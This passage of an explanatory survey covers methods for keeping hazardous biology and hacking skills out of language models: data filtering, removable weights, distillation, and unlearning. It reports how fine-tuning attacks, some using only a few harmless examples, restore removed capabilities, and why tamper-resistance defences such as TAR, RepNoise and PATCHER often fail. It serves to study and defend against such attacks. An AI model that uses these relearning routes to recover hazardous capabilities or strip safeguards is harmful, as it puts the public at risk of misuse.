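where P is the number of weights (6.86 billion) and D the number of training tokens (550 billion). That comes to 3.14 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Building and running the full two-stage filter took 2.62 × 10²⁰, or 0.83% as much. This leaves out the cost of expert labels, which the team could take from WMDP. A developer who wanted to filter a different subject would have to get its own.

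### The Deep Ignorance models

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific papers and exam-style questions, a stage developers call annealing or mid-training. The models had the same design and amount of training, so differences between them should mostly come from the filtering.

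The "strong" filter used the word list alone and removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the mid-training documents. The "weak" filter treated the pretraining data the same way but added the classifier in mid-training, and removed 4.96% of the documents there.

Before comparing the models, the researchers had to fix the test. They found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, and that three other language models could all answer 405 of them without seeing the question. They removed those 405. They also made a second version in which the model never sees the four options together. They measure how probable the model finds each answer and count the most probable one as its choice. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

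| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology proxy, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology proxy, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

On the harder version of the biology test, both filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their scores on general tests barely changed, although the filter had removed about a twelfth of the pretraining documents. The weak filter's apparent improvement on the general tests comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it may be due to chance. EleutherAI's team writes in its *Deep Ignorance* blog post that these results made them worry more about filtering too little than too much.

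The filtered models' multiple-choice scores stayed nine or ten points above chance. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the models had learned general tricks for choosing between options. They also tested whether the filtered models did badly because they had seen too few exam questions. Training on about 99,000 additional multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so unfamiliarity with the format explains little of the gap between them.

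In the results so far, filtering did no better than the best methods for suppressing knowledge in a finished model. The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its internal activity on hazardous text (the "representation rerouting" in Che and colleagues' experiments). Circuit breaking did slightly better on the multiple-choice version, and filtering did slightly better on the other version.

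The difference appeared when they trained the models further. Training on ordinary Wikipedia text restored the knowledge in the circuit-broken models but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. This matters for fine-tuned versions because most people who fine-tune a model have no interest in weapons. They could easily undo circuit breaking by accident, but they can't give a filtered model the missing knowledge unless their own data contains it.

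The researchers then trained the models on the missing material, using 305 million tokens over about 10,000 steps. The tokens came from WMDP's collection of target papers, which includes the papers that the test questions came from. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level early in this training. The filtered models also improved, but they finished below the unfiltered model's starting level. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within several hundred steps.

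O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is a lot in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips and used one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Someone who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands more. They expect good data to be harder to get than computing power, given how expensive even WMDP's fairly harmless questions and papers were to produce. They did not release the documents their filter removed. Filtering out a dangerous subject produces a collection of material about it, which could be the method's most hazardous by-product.

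The team also tried teaching the model falsehoods instead of just leaving it ignorant. They had Claude rewrite the target papers with errors and added the results to mid-training. This didn't help, and the filtered models often scored higher on the biology test afterwards. The researchers suspect that the models learned enough about the subject from the biology-like text to make better guesses.

These were weak models even for their size. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered version reached 50% on the standard WMDP biology test, and they gave none of the models chat training. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep facts out of a small model, but not how a much larger model would perform with the same gaps in its knowledge. A later section covers a 2026 re-analysis of these models that bears on how complete those gaps were.

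### When the information is in the prompt

A model that didn't learn a fact in training can still use it if the fact is in the prompt. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on summaries of the target papers and asked each question in two ways. The closed-book version contained only the question, while the open-book version also included the summary that contained the answer.

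The filtered models scored close to chance when answering from memory, but almost as well as the unfiltered model when given a relevant passage to read. Filtering had removed the facts but left the models able to understand a passage about them.

This is a serious gap, because people now commonly use models with a browser, and adding one helped gpt-oss considerably with biology. O'Brien and colleagues reply that users can search for anything the model can find by searching, which limits how much the model adds. This is true of a single fact on a web page, but it is less convincing when a task requires reading fifty papers and judging which to believe, because a model that reads well could save a novice a lot of work.

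Circuit breaking did better here because it disrupts the model whenever the topic comes up, regardless of where the information came from. A model with both defences resisted the open-book test and most other attacks. But when the researchers combined fine-tuning with open-book access, every defence they tried failed.

The same weakness could be useful for closed models. A company could train a model without the dangerous facts, keep those facts in a separate database, and connect the database only for users it has vetted.

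### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot provides the best-documented case of a developer removing material from a large open-weight model's training data and reporting the effect. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) recounts that the company noticed the model getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security-related text in the mid-training data and security tasks in the reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version it planned to release and kept the general coding tasks.

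Moonshot then compared that version with one that had kept the security data. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software such as Linux, with the usual protections switched on. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It passed if it made the program run code of its choosing within three attempts. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also includes the company's scores for two other open-weight models.

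| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro with security data kept | 90.5% |

The removal had an effect, since the released model failed twice as many tasks as the other version (19.0% against 9.5%). Allowing three attempts per task may hide part of the difference. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, the released model would succeed on about 43% of single attempts and the other version on about 54%.

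Still, the new training raised the score by 57 points over Kimi K3 when Moonshot kept the security data, and removing that data reduced the gain by less than 10 points. So about five-sixths of the improvement did not depend on the material Moonshot removed. The filter may have missed a lot of security material, or a model that gets much better at programming in general may also get much better at exploiting programs. Moonshot has published too little about its filter for outsiders to tell, though the second explanation probably accounts for a good part of the remaining gain.

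The company said it wanted only to ensure that its open weights didn't "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review, and that cyber capabilities should spread gradually. The company may also have had regulation in mind, because a week earlier China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware.

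Maier objects that nobody outside Moonshot can check the test, because the company has not published it, and that 81% is a high score for a model anyone can download. This also may not have been filtering in the *Deep Ignorance* sense. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained Kimi K3, so the removal came too late to affect what K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The main advantage of filtering over unlearning is resistance to further training, and nobody has shown that K3.1 Pro has it. Moonshot has reported no test of fine-tuning the released model on security tasks. A model that already knows how software fails and has only missed some practice might catch up quickly.

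Outside testers have since measured the model's hacking ability, though they had no access to the version that kept the security data. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave K3.1 Pro 64% on its index of cybersecurity tests before the weights came out. Kimi K3 had scored 41% and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash 57%. Moonshot's own test had put DeepSeek's model ahead. The two rankings conflict on whether K3.1 Pro raised the level of hacking ability available in open weights, though Moonshot had not promised to avoid raising it.

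The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 2026) compares the two models on three new simulated company networks. It calls K3.1 Pro the first open-weight model to reach the level of Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, though neither model completed the hardest network. Their similar performance supports Moonshot's claim to be at least three months behind the closed frontier, since K3.1 Pro came out about four months after Mythos 5. It also means that the removal did not stop K3.1 Pro from carrying out long attacks. Faisal's *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks and that each successful run cost about $42.

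The institute tested K3.1 Pro as released, through Moonshot's online service, so its result is a lower bound on what someone could do by downloading the weights and training the model further.

### Confining a skill to removable weights

Filtering depends on finding nearly all the dangerous documents. Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, tolerates more missed documents. The developer sets aside a small part of the model, steers the unwanted knowledge into it during training, and deletes that part afterward.

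Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, present an improved version from Anthropic and its fellows programme. They divide the weights into a removable part and a permanent part, and they sort the training documents into three groups:

| Document | Weights the model uses | Weights that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | All | Removable part only |
| Labelled as safe | Permanent part only | Permanent part only |
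| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training the model on safe text with its removable weights disabled teaches it to work without them. After training, the developer sets these weights to zero.

When a filter misses an unwanted document, the model learns from it. This method limits the effect of such misses. Suppose that the unwanted subject is Spanish and the labels miss some Spanish stories. By the time the model trains on one of these, the removable part already handles Spanish, so most of the adjustment happens there. Shilov and colleagues confirmed this by measuring which weights the unlabelled Spanish text changed most.

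The first test was to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. Whenever the labels missed some of the Spanish, the method removed more of it than filtering did, though the model's English was slightly worse. In models of 8 to 64 million parameters, less Spanish leaked into the part of the model meant to be kept as the models got bigger.

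A more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. For any given level of general knowledge, the new method left the model worse at biology than either of two filters did. One filter removed only biology articles, and the other also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science. The new method needed about 6% more computing to reach the same general ability.

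Shilov and colleagues then trained the models on biology until they matched a model that had never lost its biology knowledge. A model edited with RMU, the unlearning method from the previous section, needed 13 million tokens. The model trained with the narrow filter needed 85 million, and the models trained with the broad filter and the new method each needed 92 million. The new method therefore resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, while removing less harmless knowledge.

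All of this is at a tiny scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro has over ten thousand times as many weights as the Wikipedia model. The researchers also measured only how well the models predicted text about biology, which is very different from a practical skill. If the method works in large models, a developer could train one model, keep the complete version for vetted users, and publish the version with the part removed.

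### Distilling an unlearned model into a fresh one

Another approach is to apply unlearning to one model and then train a second model, with new weights, only on the first model's outputs. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee and colleagues (2025) reasoned that the second model would copy the first model's behavior without acquiring any knowledge that remained in the first model but didn't appear in its outputs.

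They took a pretrained model and applied one of three unlearning methods, including RMU. They then created a student of the same design with random weights and trained it to match the unlearned model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text. For each token, training minimises

Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

where the sum runs over every possible next token y, p(y) is the probability that the unlearned model gives it, and q(y) is the student's. The result is zero when the two agree exactly.

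The students relearned the removed capability much more slowly than models that had only gone through unlearning. The method doesn't require labeling the whole pretraining collection, as filtering does, but it does require training a new model from random weights. For a very large model, that would take far more compute than ordinary unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues note that the experiments covered only models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 steps.

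The student can also learn any unwanted knowledge that still shows in its teacher's outputs. For example, the knowledge that Proud and Fram brought out with yes-or-no questions shows up in an edited model's output probabilities, which the student learns to copy. Lee and colleagues suggest that the outcome can depend on how well the original unlearning separated the unwanted capability from the model's other capabilities. A sensible next experiment would be to distil a model edited with one of the stronger 2026 methods, such as RepSelect.

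### Biological sequence models

Some models learn from DNA instead of human language. Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released with open weights in 2025, predicts the next letter in a genome much as a chatbot predicts the next word. Biologists use such models to judge which mutations are likely to be harmful and to design new sequences. To reduce the risk of misuse, Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes people, animals and plants. The released model was poor at predicting those sequences, as the developers intended.

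Genomes come labelled by species, so a developer can remove a whole category without a word list or a classifier. Even so, when Wei and colleagues tested this kind of exclusion in 2025, further training brought back some of the missing ability fairly quickly, and some relevant information was already present in the model's internal activity before that training. Casper and colleagues count this work among the cases where filtering "more niche science topics" did not build a durable safeguard.

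A likely reason is that the excluded viruses follow many of the same biological rules as the organisms left in the training data, so the model had already learned most of what it needed and lacked only the details specific to those viruses. Predicting a sequence better is also far from being able to design a working virus, so the result is better evidence of how long the exclusion lasts than of how dangerous the model is.

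### Which skills can be filtered?

Filtering works best on knowledge that a model can get only from a small and recognisable set of documents. For example, a model cannot deduce which mutations appeared in a particular experiment, however capable it is, so it has to guess if the papers reporting them were left out of its training data.

Leaving dangerous material out of training works badly for attitudes and habits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other teams that filtered toxic and harmful text out of pretraining data. After safety training, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. One proposed explanation is that a model has to understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this applies to tendencies that take no precise knowledge, such as rudeness or going along with harmful requests, but not to scientific facts.

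Hacking falls between the two. Some of it is factual, such as the details of a known flaw, and a filter can remove that. But much of the skill lies in reading code closely and noticing where it does something its author didn't intend, which is also how a good programmer finds ordinary bugs. The reinforcement learning experiments described earlier suggest that training can build new procedures out of skills a model already has. A developer who removes every document about exploits but trains hard on debugging leaves most of the underlying skills in place. Casper and colleagues treat it as an open question whether filtering can limit skills this closely tied to useful ones, and the small effect in K3.1 Pro suggests that it can't do so without weakening the useful ones too.

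Casper and colleagues observe that the durable results from filtering came from removing entire fields, while narrower exclusions have tended to fail. OpenAI halved some biology datasets for gpt-oss with little visible effect, which fits that pattern. But broad filters also remove more of the information that legitimate users need. A model trained on almost no material about dangerous viruses is safer to publish, but much less useful to someone developing a vaccine against one.

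## How much further training brings a removed capability back?

With most unlearning methods, very little further training brings a removed capability back. In one experiment, ten examples containing none of the removed material restored most of a model's score on a test of hazardous biology. Someone who fine-tunes a model for a harmless purpose can therefore revive a dangerous skill by accident. Developers have responded by training models to resist further training. Several of these defences looked strong in their developers' own tests but failed when other researchers changed the tests slightly. Some defences from 2026 work better, though mostly against attacks that are short or similar to those used in their training.

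### Telling hidden knowledge from absent knowledge

If an unlearned model starts answering correctly after more training, the training may have uncovered knowledge that was in the weights all along, or it may have taught the model again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, proposed a test that separates the two:

1. Choose a large number of independent facts, so that nobody could work out one of them from the others.
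2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Split them at random into two groups, T and V.
4. Train the unlearned model on the facts in T.
5. Ask it about the facts in V.

The training in step 4 contains no information about the facts in V, so a model that now gets them right must have retained them through unlearning. The method works because unlearning was applied to both groups in the same way, so training that undoes the suppression of T tends to undo the suppression of V as well.

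The test fails if the facts are not independent. For example, if T includes the date of an armistice and V includes a question about when the war ended, the model can learn the answer from T. Some WMDP questions draw on the same piece of information, so Deeb and Roger made a version with less overlap.

They also gave a strict definition of removal. Take the question of whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has really removed the answer (1948), the weights should look no different from how they would have looked if the answer had been 1949. In symbols,

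I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, θ is the model's weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards, and I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. Nobody can calculate this directly for a real language model, so accuracy on V serves as an estimate.

### How much came back

Deeb and Roger mainly used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on wrong answers. Three of their four datasets covered facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, general exam questions and the reduced version of WMDP. Each test retrained the model on 628 questions and measured it on 157 others. Unlearning used facts written as plain sentences, while retraining and the final test used multiple-choice questions.

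They measured the result as

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

The recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods on all three sets of pretrained facts. Stronger unlearning did not prevent recovery. In one series on the event years, RMU damaged the model so badly that its accuracy on knowledge it was meant to keep fell to 25%, yet retraining still brought back much of what RMU was supposed to remove.

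The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge the attacker regains, because guessing alone scores about 25% on four-option questions. If the original model scores 60%, a recovery rate of 88% means a score of about 53%. That is 28 of the original model's 35 points above guessing, or roughly 80% of the knowledge.

The fourth set gave a very different result. It consisted of random birthdays for made-up names, which the researchers had taught the model by fine-tuning. After unlearning with RMU the recovery rate was again high, but with the other two methods it was below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored up to 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods seem to have removed nearly everything. (The first version of this experiment gave some names two different birthdays, and the unlearned facts then appeared to come back. Correcting the error reversed the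 result.)

One possible reason is that fine-tuning adds facts superficially, which would fit the wrapper experiments of Jain and colleagues. This is only one data set, but it is a reason for caution about unlearning tests that use invented facts, such as the 200 fictitious authors on which NPO did well. A method that removes facts added by fine-tuning may do much worse on knowledge the model learned from thousands of documents.

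### Objections to the test

The test could be too harsh when the removed knowledge is closely connected, as in a novel. If an edit removed everything a model knew about Harry Potter and left its other knowledge intact, training on a few details from the books might also bring back others, even though the knowledge had gone. This is much less likely for the exact years of unrelated events. And if a little training can restore the knowledge, the edit offers little protection anyway.

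Exact years came back with retraining, although they too are fairly isolated facts. This weakens another objection, that the birthdays may have stayed lost because they were random. On that view, the model had to store each birthday separately, so retraining on some could not help with the others.

The more worrying possibility is that the test is too lenient. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, so uncovering some would not uncover the rest. Deeb and Roger tried to build a hard case like this. They taught a model random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then hid some of them by training only the second half, while also training it to keep answering about other people's birthdays. Accuracy fell to 35% on the hidden birthdays, compared with 82% on those the model was supposed to keep, but retraining quickly raised accuracy on the hidden ones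 to 83%. A model that reveals its knowledge only when given a secret password might still pass the test if someone found a way to make that restriction survive fine-tuning.

The test also works better for facts than for skills. Programming is hard to divide into hundreds of independent pieces, so a developer needs another method to check whether a model has lost the ability to write exploits.

### Reviving a skill by accident

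Some retraining data is unrelated to the removed facts. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained versions of Zephyr-7B in which unlearning had suppressed hazardous biology on ten examples from the retain set. They did the same with a model trained to refuse questions on the subject. The original Zephyr-7B scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

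| Safeguard | Score before the ten examples | Score after | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| Refusal training | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

General knowledge fell by less than two points, and with 1,000 examples all three models recovered completely. RMU was easier to undo than ordinary refusal training, and NPO was slightly harder. By this measure, unlearning was not clearly a stronger safeguard than refusal training.

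The retain set covers general biology, so the examples came from the same field as the hazardous facts, though they were unrelated to the facts themselves. A university fine-tuning such a model as a biology tutor would use similar material. It would then probably test the model on coursework and never check for the hazardous knowledge.

Researchers disagree about which harmless data is most likely to restore a removed capability. The results of *BLUR* (2025), a set of tests for unlearning, supported the idea that data on a similar topic is the most effective. But Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that some models in that comparison had received more training than others, because the data sets differed in size and each model went through its set once. When they gave every model the same number of steps and recorded its best score along the way, most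 of the advantage of related topics disappeared. On questions about Harry Potter, meaningless filler text did about as well as descriptions of the character.

Yoon and colleagues think the form of the retraining sentences matters more than their subject. They made a Llama model forget ten invented authors, then tested whether retraining let it give their full names again. One retraining set contained other questions about the same authors, such as where they were born, and the second contained questions about the full names of different authors. The second set restored more of the forgotten names under all three unlearning methods. With gradient ascent at one strength, the second set needed only a few steps to restore names, while the first restored none even after many steps.

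Unlearning may have mostly taught the model not to answer questions of that form, and practice with similar questions may have reversed this. If so, training on a harmless quiz-style data set could be riskier than training on a textbook about the forbidden subject. However, the facts about the invented authors were taught through fine-tuning, as the birthdays were, so the relative importance of topic and form may differ for knowledge learned in pretraining.

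The proposed remedy is for the developer to rewrite the questions the model should forget in many forms before unlearning, so that suppressing just one form is not enough. This made accidental recovery less likely and reduced the damage to the model's other abilities.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a more general explanation. Training a model on one text changes how likely it is to produce other texts, and the change is larger when the model processes the two texts in similar ways. Training on harmless text can therefore make a suppressed answer more likely, even if the text doesn't contain that answer. The theory covers only knowledge that a model gained in fine-tuning.

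Accidental recovery also happens in vision models and image generators. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes earlier work on vision models in which fine-tuning only on retained data restored accuracy on the forgotten data for most unlearning methods, though a retrained model resisted this recovery. In image generators, fine-tuning on unrelated concepts can bring back a concept that a developer has erased.

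### Training a model to resist training

Two methods from 2024 tried to prevent recovery. One is RepNoise, the method from the Perl experiments that scrambles a model's internal activity on unwanted material. The hope is that later training will then find nothing useful to build on. The other, Tamper Attack Resistance or TAR, makes the model practise against attacks. It starts with a model that has been through a similar scrambling step, and then repeats a cycle:

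1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on harmful material, as an attacker would.
2. Measure how harmful the copy has become.
3. Adjust the original model so that the same attack would succeed less well next time.
4. Train on ordinary text too, so that the model stays useful.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, write the quantity that TAR minimises in roughly this form:

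average over simulated attacks of H(attack(θ)) + λ × R(θ)

Here H is the harmfulness of the model after an attack, R is its loss on ordinary text, and λ sets the balance between them. Ordinary safety training would use H(θ), the harmfulness of the model as released. TAR instead looks for weights from which an attacker's training makes little progress.

A Llama 2 model treated with RepNoise still refused more than 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The TAR paper reported resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of further training and tested the method against 28 simulated attacks, most of them variations on fine-tuning.

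### Why the durability claims were fragile

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, repeated these tests. For RepNoise they used the developers' own model, code, data and settings, except that they shuffled the training examples, which the original code presented in a fixed order. They ran each attack five times. At two of the three training strengths in the original study, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. An attacker could therefore have beaten the defence by repeating the same attack a few more times.

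TAR failed in the same way when its developers' attacks were repeated with different random seeds. The defences were also weaker under other small changes, such as running the same attack with a different program, altering the training slightly, or rewording the test questions.

Qi and colleagues tested each defence only against the kinds of attack it was claimed to resist. RepNoise's developers had already acknowledged that more aggressive fine-tuning could break it. Deeb and Roger also tested a RepNoise model. They searched widely over training settings and recovered as much of the removed capability as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

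Che and colleagues used different attacks, and their best tampering attack raised a TAR model's score only from 28% to 36%. Their findings are compatible with these results, because one successful attack is enough to disprove a claim of general resistance. The score can also be misleading, as Qi and colleagues found that accuracy on WMDP is sometimes unrelated to whether a model has really lost the knowledge.

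In 2026, *TamperBench* confirmed the pattern on a larger scale. It tested 21 models of up to 8 billion parameters against nine kinds of tampering, with 40 configurations of each. It counted only attacks that lowered a model's general knowledge score by no more than a tenth, since a model that complies with every request but has lost its knowledge is of little use to a criminal. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model's worst result was above 0.74. Fine-tuning on harmless data also made the models more harmful, though by less.

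TAR lowered the worst score of one Llama model by 0.12. It also cut the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test from about 45% to 18%, and only 8 points of that loss came from failing to follow the answer format. Six other defences did no better at resisting full-strength attacks without damaging the model. Some helped against a much weaker attack that used at most 64 training steps and mostly harmless data. For example, Booster, once tuned against that attack, reduced the resulting harmfulness of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. That could be worthwhile protection against accidents, but a determined attacker would use a stronger attack.

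### Defences from 2026

The difficulty with TAR's approach is cost. Each adjustment to the model needs a new simulated attack, so developers keep the attacks short, and real attackers can train for longer. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method called PATCHER that gets round this by using each simulated attack many times. It runs a long attack, records the total change in the weights as δ, and then trains the model to minimise

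α × L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L(θ)

where L is low when the model answers harmful requests safely and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term asks for safe answers even after someone adds the attacker's change to the weights. In the main version, one δ serves for 1,000 training steps before the method calculates a new one. Longer simulated attacks helped considerably as they grew from 50 to 300 steps, and less after that.

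The researchers attacked a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with 2,000 steps of full fine-tuning. When the attack data came from the same collection as the defence's simulated attacks, the PATCHER model complied with 18.2% of harmful requests on one test, compared with 56.0% for a model with ordinary safety training. With data from a second collection, the figures were 37.1% and 70.4%, and with a third they were 71.4% and 76.1%. The defence therefore depends a good deal on how well the simulated attacks match the data an attacker uses.

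*Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to keep further training from changing the weights that would learn a forbidden capability. Training adjusts a weight according to how strongly a small change in it would affect the output. Many units inside a language model barely respond to changes in their input when that input is very negative, so training hardly changes the weights feeding them. The method briefly trains a disposable copy of the model on forbidden material to find out which units become more active. It then pushes those units in the original model into the unresponsive range.

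On WMDP biology, the defended Zephyr model scored 34.1% after most of a 150-step attack, and the undefended one 65.4%. The defended model's score was barely lower than the 34.8% for plain RMU in the same test. Another experiment tried to stop models from learning about invented authors. The defence worked fairly well on some small models. On the largest, with 9 billion parameters, it roughly halved what an attacker could extract if the developer had trained against exactly the facts that the attacker later used. When the attacker used different facts about the same authors, slightly more could be extracted from the defended model than from the undefended one (92.9% against 90.9%).

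The best result on Deeb and Roger's test comes from Xiao and colleagues, whose method changes the minor directions of a model's internal activity. Llama-3.1-8B scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity part of WMDP before unlearning, 25.9% after it, and 31.6% after retraining on other removed facts. With the unlearning method they built on, retraining raised the score from 27.3% to 55.8%. The improvement depended partly on an earlier technique that also avoids the dominant directions. Without that technique, retraining brought the score back to 52.0%.

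They estimate how much of the change along one direction comes back after a given amount of retraining as

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−c × σ² × steps)

where σ² is how much the model's activity normally varies in that direction and c is a constant. Suppose that c × σ² is 0.05 for a dominant direction. After 50 steps, about 92% of the change has come back. In a direction with a hundredth of the variation, only 2.5% has, and reaching 92% would take 5,000 steps. The formula relies on a simplified picture of training, but it explains why an edit can survive a short attack without being permanent.

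All of these results concern fine-tuning, and Kuo and colleagues found that some defences built to withstand it can fail without any retraining.

### What recovery costs

Most papers report the amount of training needed for recovery as a number of steps. Step counts are hard to compare because a step can include any number of examples. A 2,000-step attack with 4 examples per step uses 8,000 examples, while a 500-step attack with 64 per step uses 32,000, four times as many.

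Counting examples makes more sense when data is the obstacle. It takes very few to restore a suppressed skill. Łucki and colleagues used ten, and in Proud and Fram's experiments eight brought back at least half of the lost Perl skill. But an example can be a single letter or a whole scientific paper, and an attacker can train on the same one repeatedly. Counting tokens accounts for length and allows a comparison with the original training, as in the *Deep Ignorance* attack on filtered models, which used about 300 million tokens.

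The amount of computation an attack takes depends on the model's size as well as the number of training tokens. By the formula that O'Brien and colleagues used for their training runs, that attack took about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ operations. Training a model with ten times as many weights on the same number of tokens would take ten times as many operations.

The same attack used two chips for 17 hours, which would cost about $100 at an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip. This excludes failed attempts, the attacker's time and the data, though harmless examples that undo an unlearning method cost almost nothing.

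Defences also take computing time and memory. PATCHER took 2.25 hours, compared with one hour for ordinary safety training. A version that ran the attacks and the defence in parallel took 1.55 hours but needed more than twice the memory of ordinary training.

None of these measures shows by itself whether a capability was hidden or absent. Deeb and Roger point out that a count of steps or examples has no reliable baseline, since even a model that never had the knowledge will eventually learn it. The unlearned model has to be compared with such a model. In Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, for example, the model edited with RMU regained its biology knowledge with about 15% as many tokens as the model trained with the narrow filter, which had to learn the subject almost from scratch. *When Forgotten Facts Return* describes a similar standard, in which an unlearned model should do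 no better after further training than a model retrained without the data.

Even a good measure needs a clear description of the attacker. Qi and colleagues give the example of household safes, where a TL-15 rating means that a safe can hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common tools, not that it is impossible to open. A claim about a model could likewise specify the attacker's kind of training, data and budget.

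### A score for the whole attack

A test before and after an attack can miss how long a defence lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, therefore test the model every 100 steps during a 500-step attack. At each point they calculate

score = safety × capability

Safety is the share of WMDP biology questions that the model gets wrong, and capability is its average accuracy on three general tests. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the curve of these scores. Dividing it by the length of the attack gives a number between 0 and 1.

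In an invented example with three models, the first two have a capability of 0.60 throughout, and their safety drops from 0.75 to 0.40 when the defence fails. The third model's defence never fails, but its capability is only 0.25.

| Step | Late failure | Early failure | Damaged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 200 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 300 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
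| 400 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| **Integral** | **0.39** | **0.26** | **0.19** |

The area is calculated by averaging the scores at the two ends of each 100-step interval, then taking the mean of those averages. For the first model the averages are 0.45, 0.45, 0.45, 0.345 and 0.24, which gives an area of 0.39. The first two models would have scored the same on a simple before-and-after test, and the third would have ranked first on a test of safety alone.

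In the published ranking of eleven models, a TAR model came last with 0.145 because it had lost most of its general ability. The top two models, Phi-3-Mini (0.358) and Qwen3 1.7B (0.334), had no special defence. The integral is higher for models that knew little biology to begin with, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model resists further training. A better measure of a defence would be the difference between a model's scores with and without it.

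Even that comparison can't quite be made here, because the best defended Llama, which scored 0.321, was a Llama 3, while the undefended one, which scored 0.316, was a Llama 3.1. Each test also had only 100 questions, which gives each accuracy figure a margin of error of up to about ten percentage points, so the half-point gap between the two scores is not meaningful.

### Setting the results side by side

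| Study | What the safeguard suppressed | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deeb and Roger | Facts from pretraining | 628 questions on other removed facts | At least 88% of original accuracy |
| Łucki and colleagues | Hazardous biology, with RMU | 10 harmless examples | 61.6%, originally 64.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | Cybersecurity facts | Other removed facts | 31.6%, originally 57.6% |
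| Li, Wang and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Up to 150 steps on separate documents | 34.1%, undefended 65.4% |
| PATCHER | Willingness to help with harm | 2,000 steps, familiar data | 18.2% of requests, ordinary safety training 56.0% |
| PATCHER | Willingness to help with harm | 2,000 steps, least favourable data | 71.4% of requests, ordinary safety training 76.1% |
| *TamperBench* | Willingness to help with harm, with TAR | Worst of nine kinds of tampering | Harmfulness 0.76, undefended 0.88 |

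The last three rows measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, and the others measure what it knows, so their percentages cannot be compared directly. PATCHER was tested for 2,000 steps, but this does not show that it is tougher than a defence tested for 150, because the two attacks had different goals, data and models. *TamperBench* searched for the most damaging attack on each model, while some of the other studies ran a fixed attack, which makes a defence look better.

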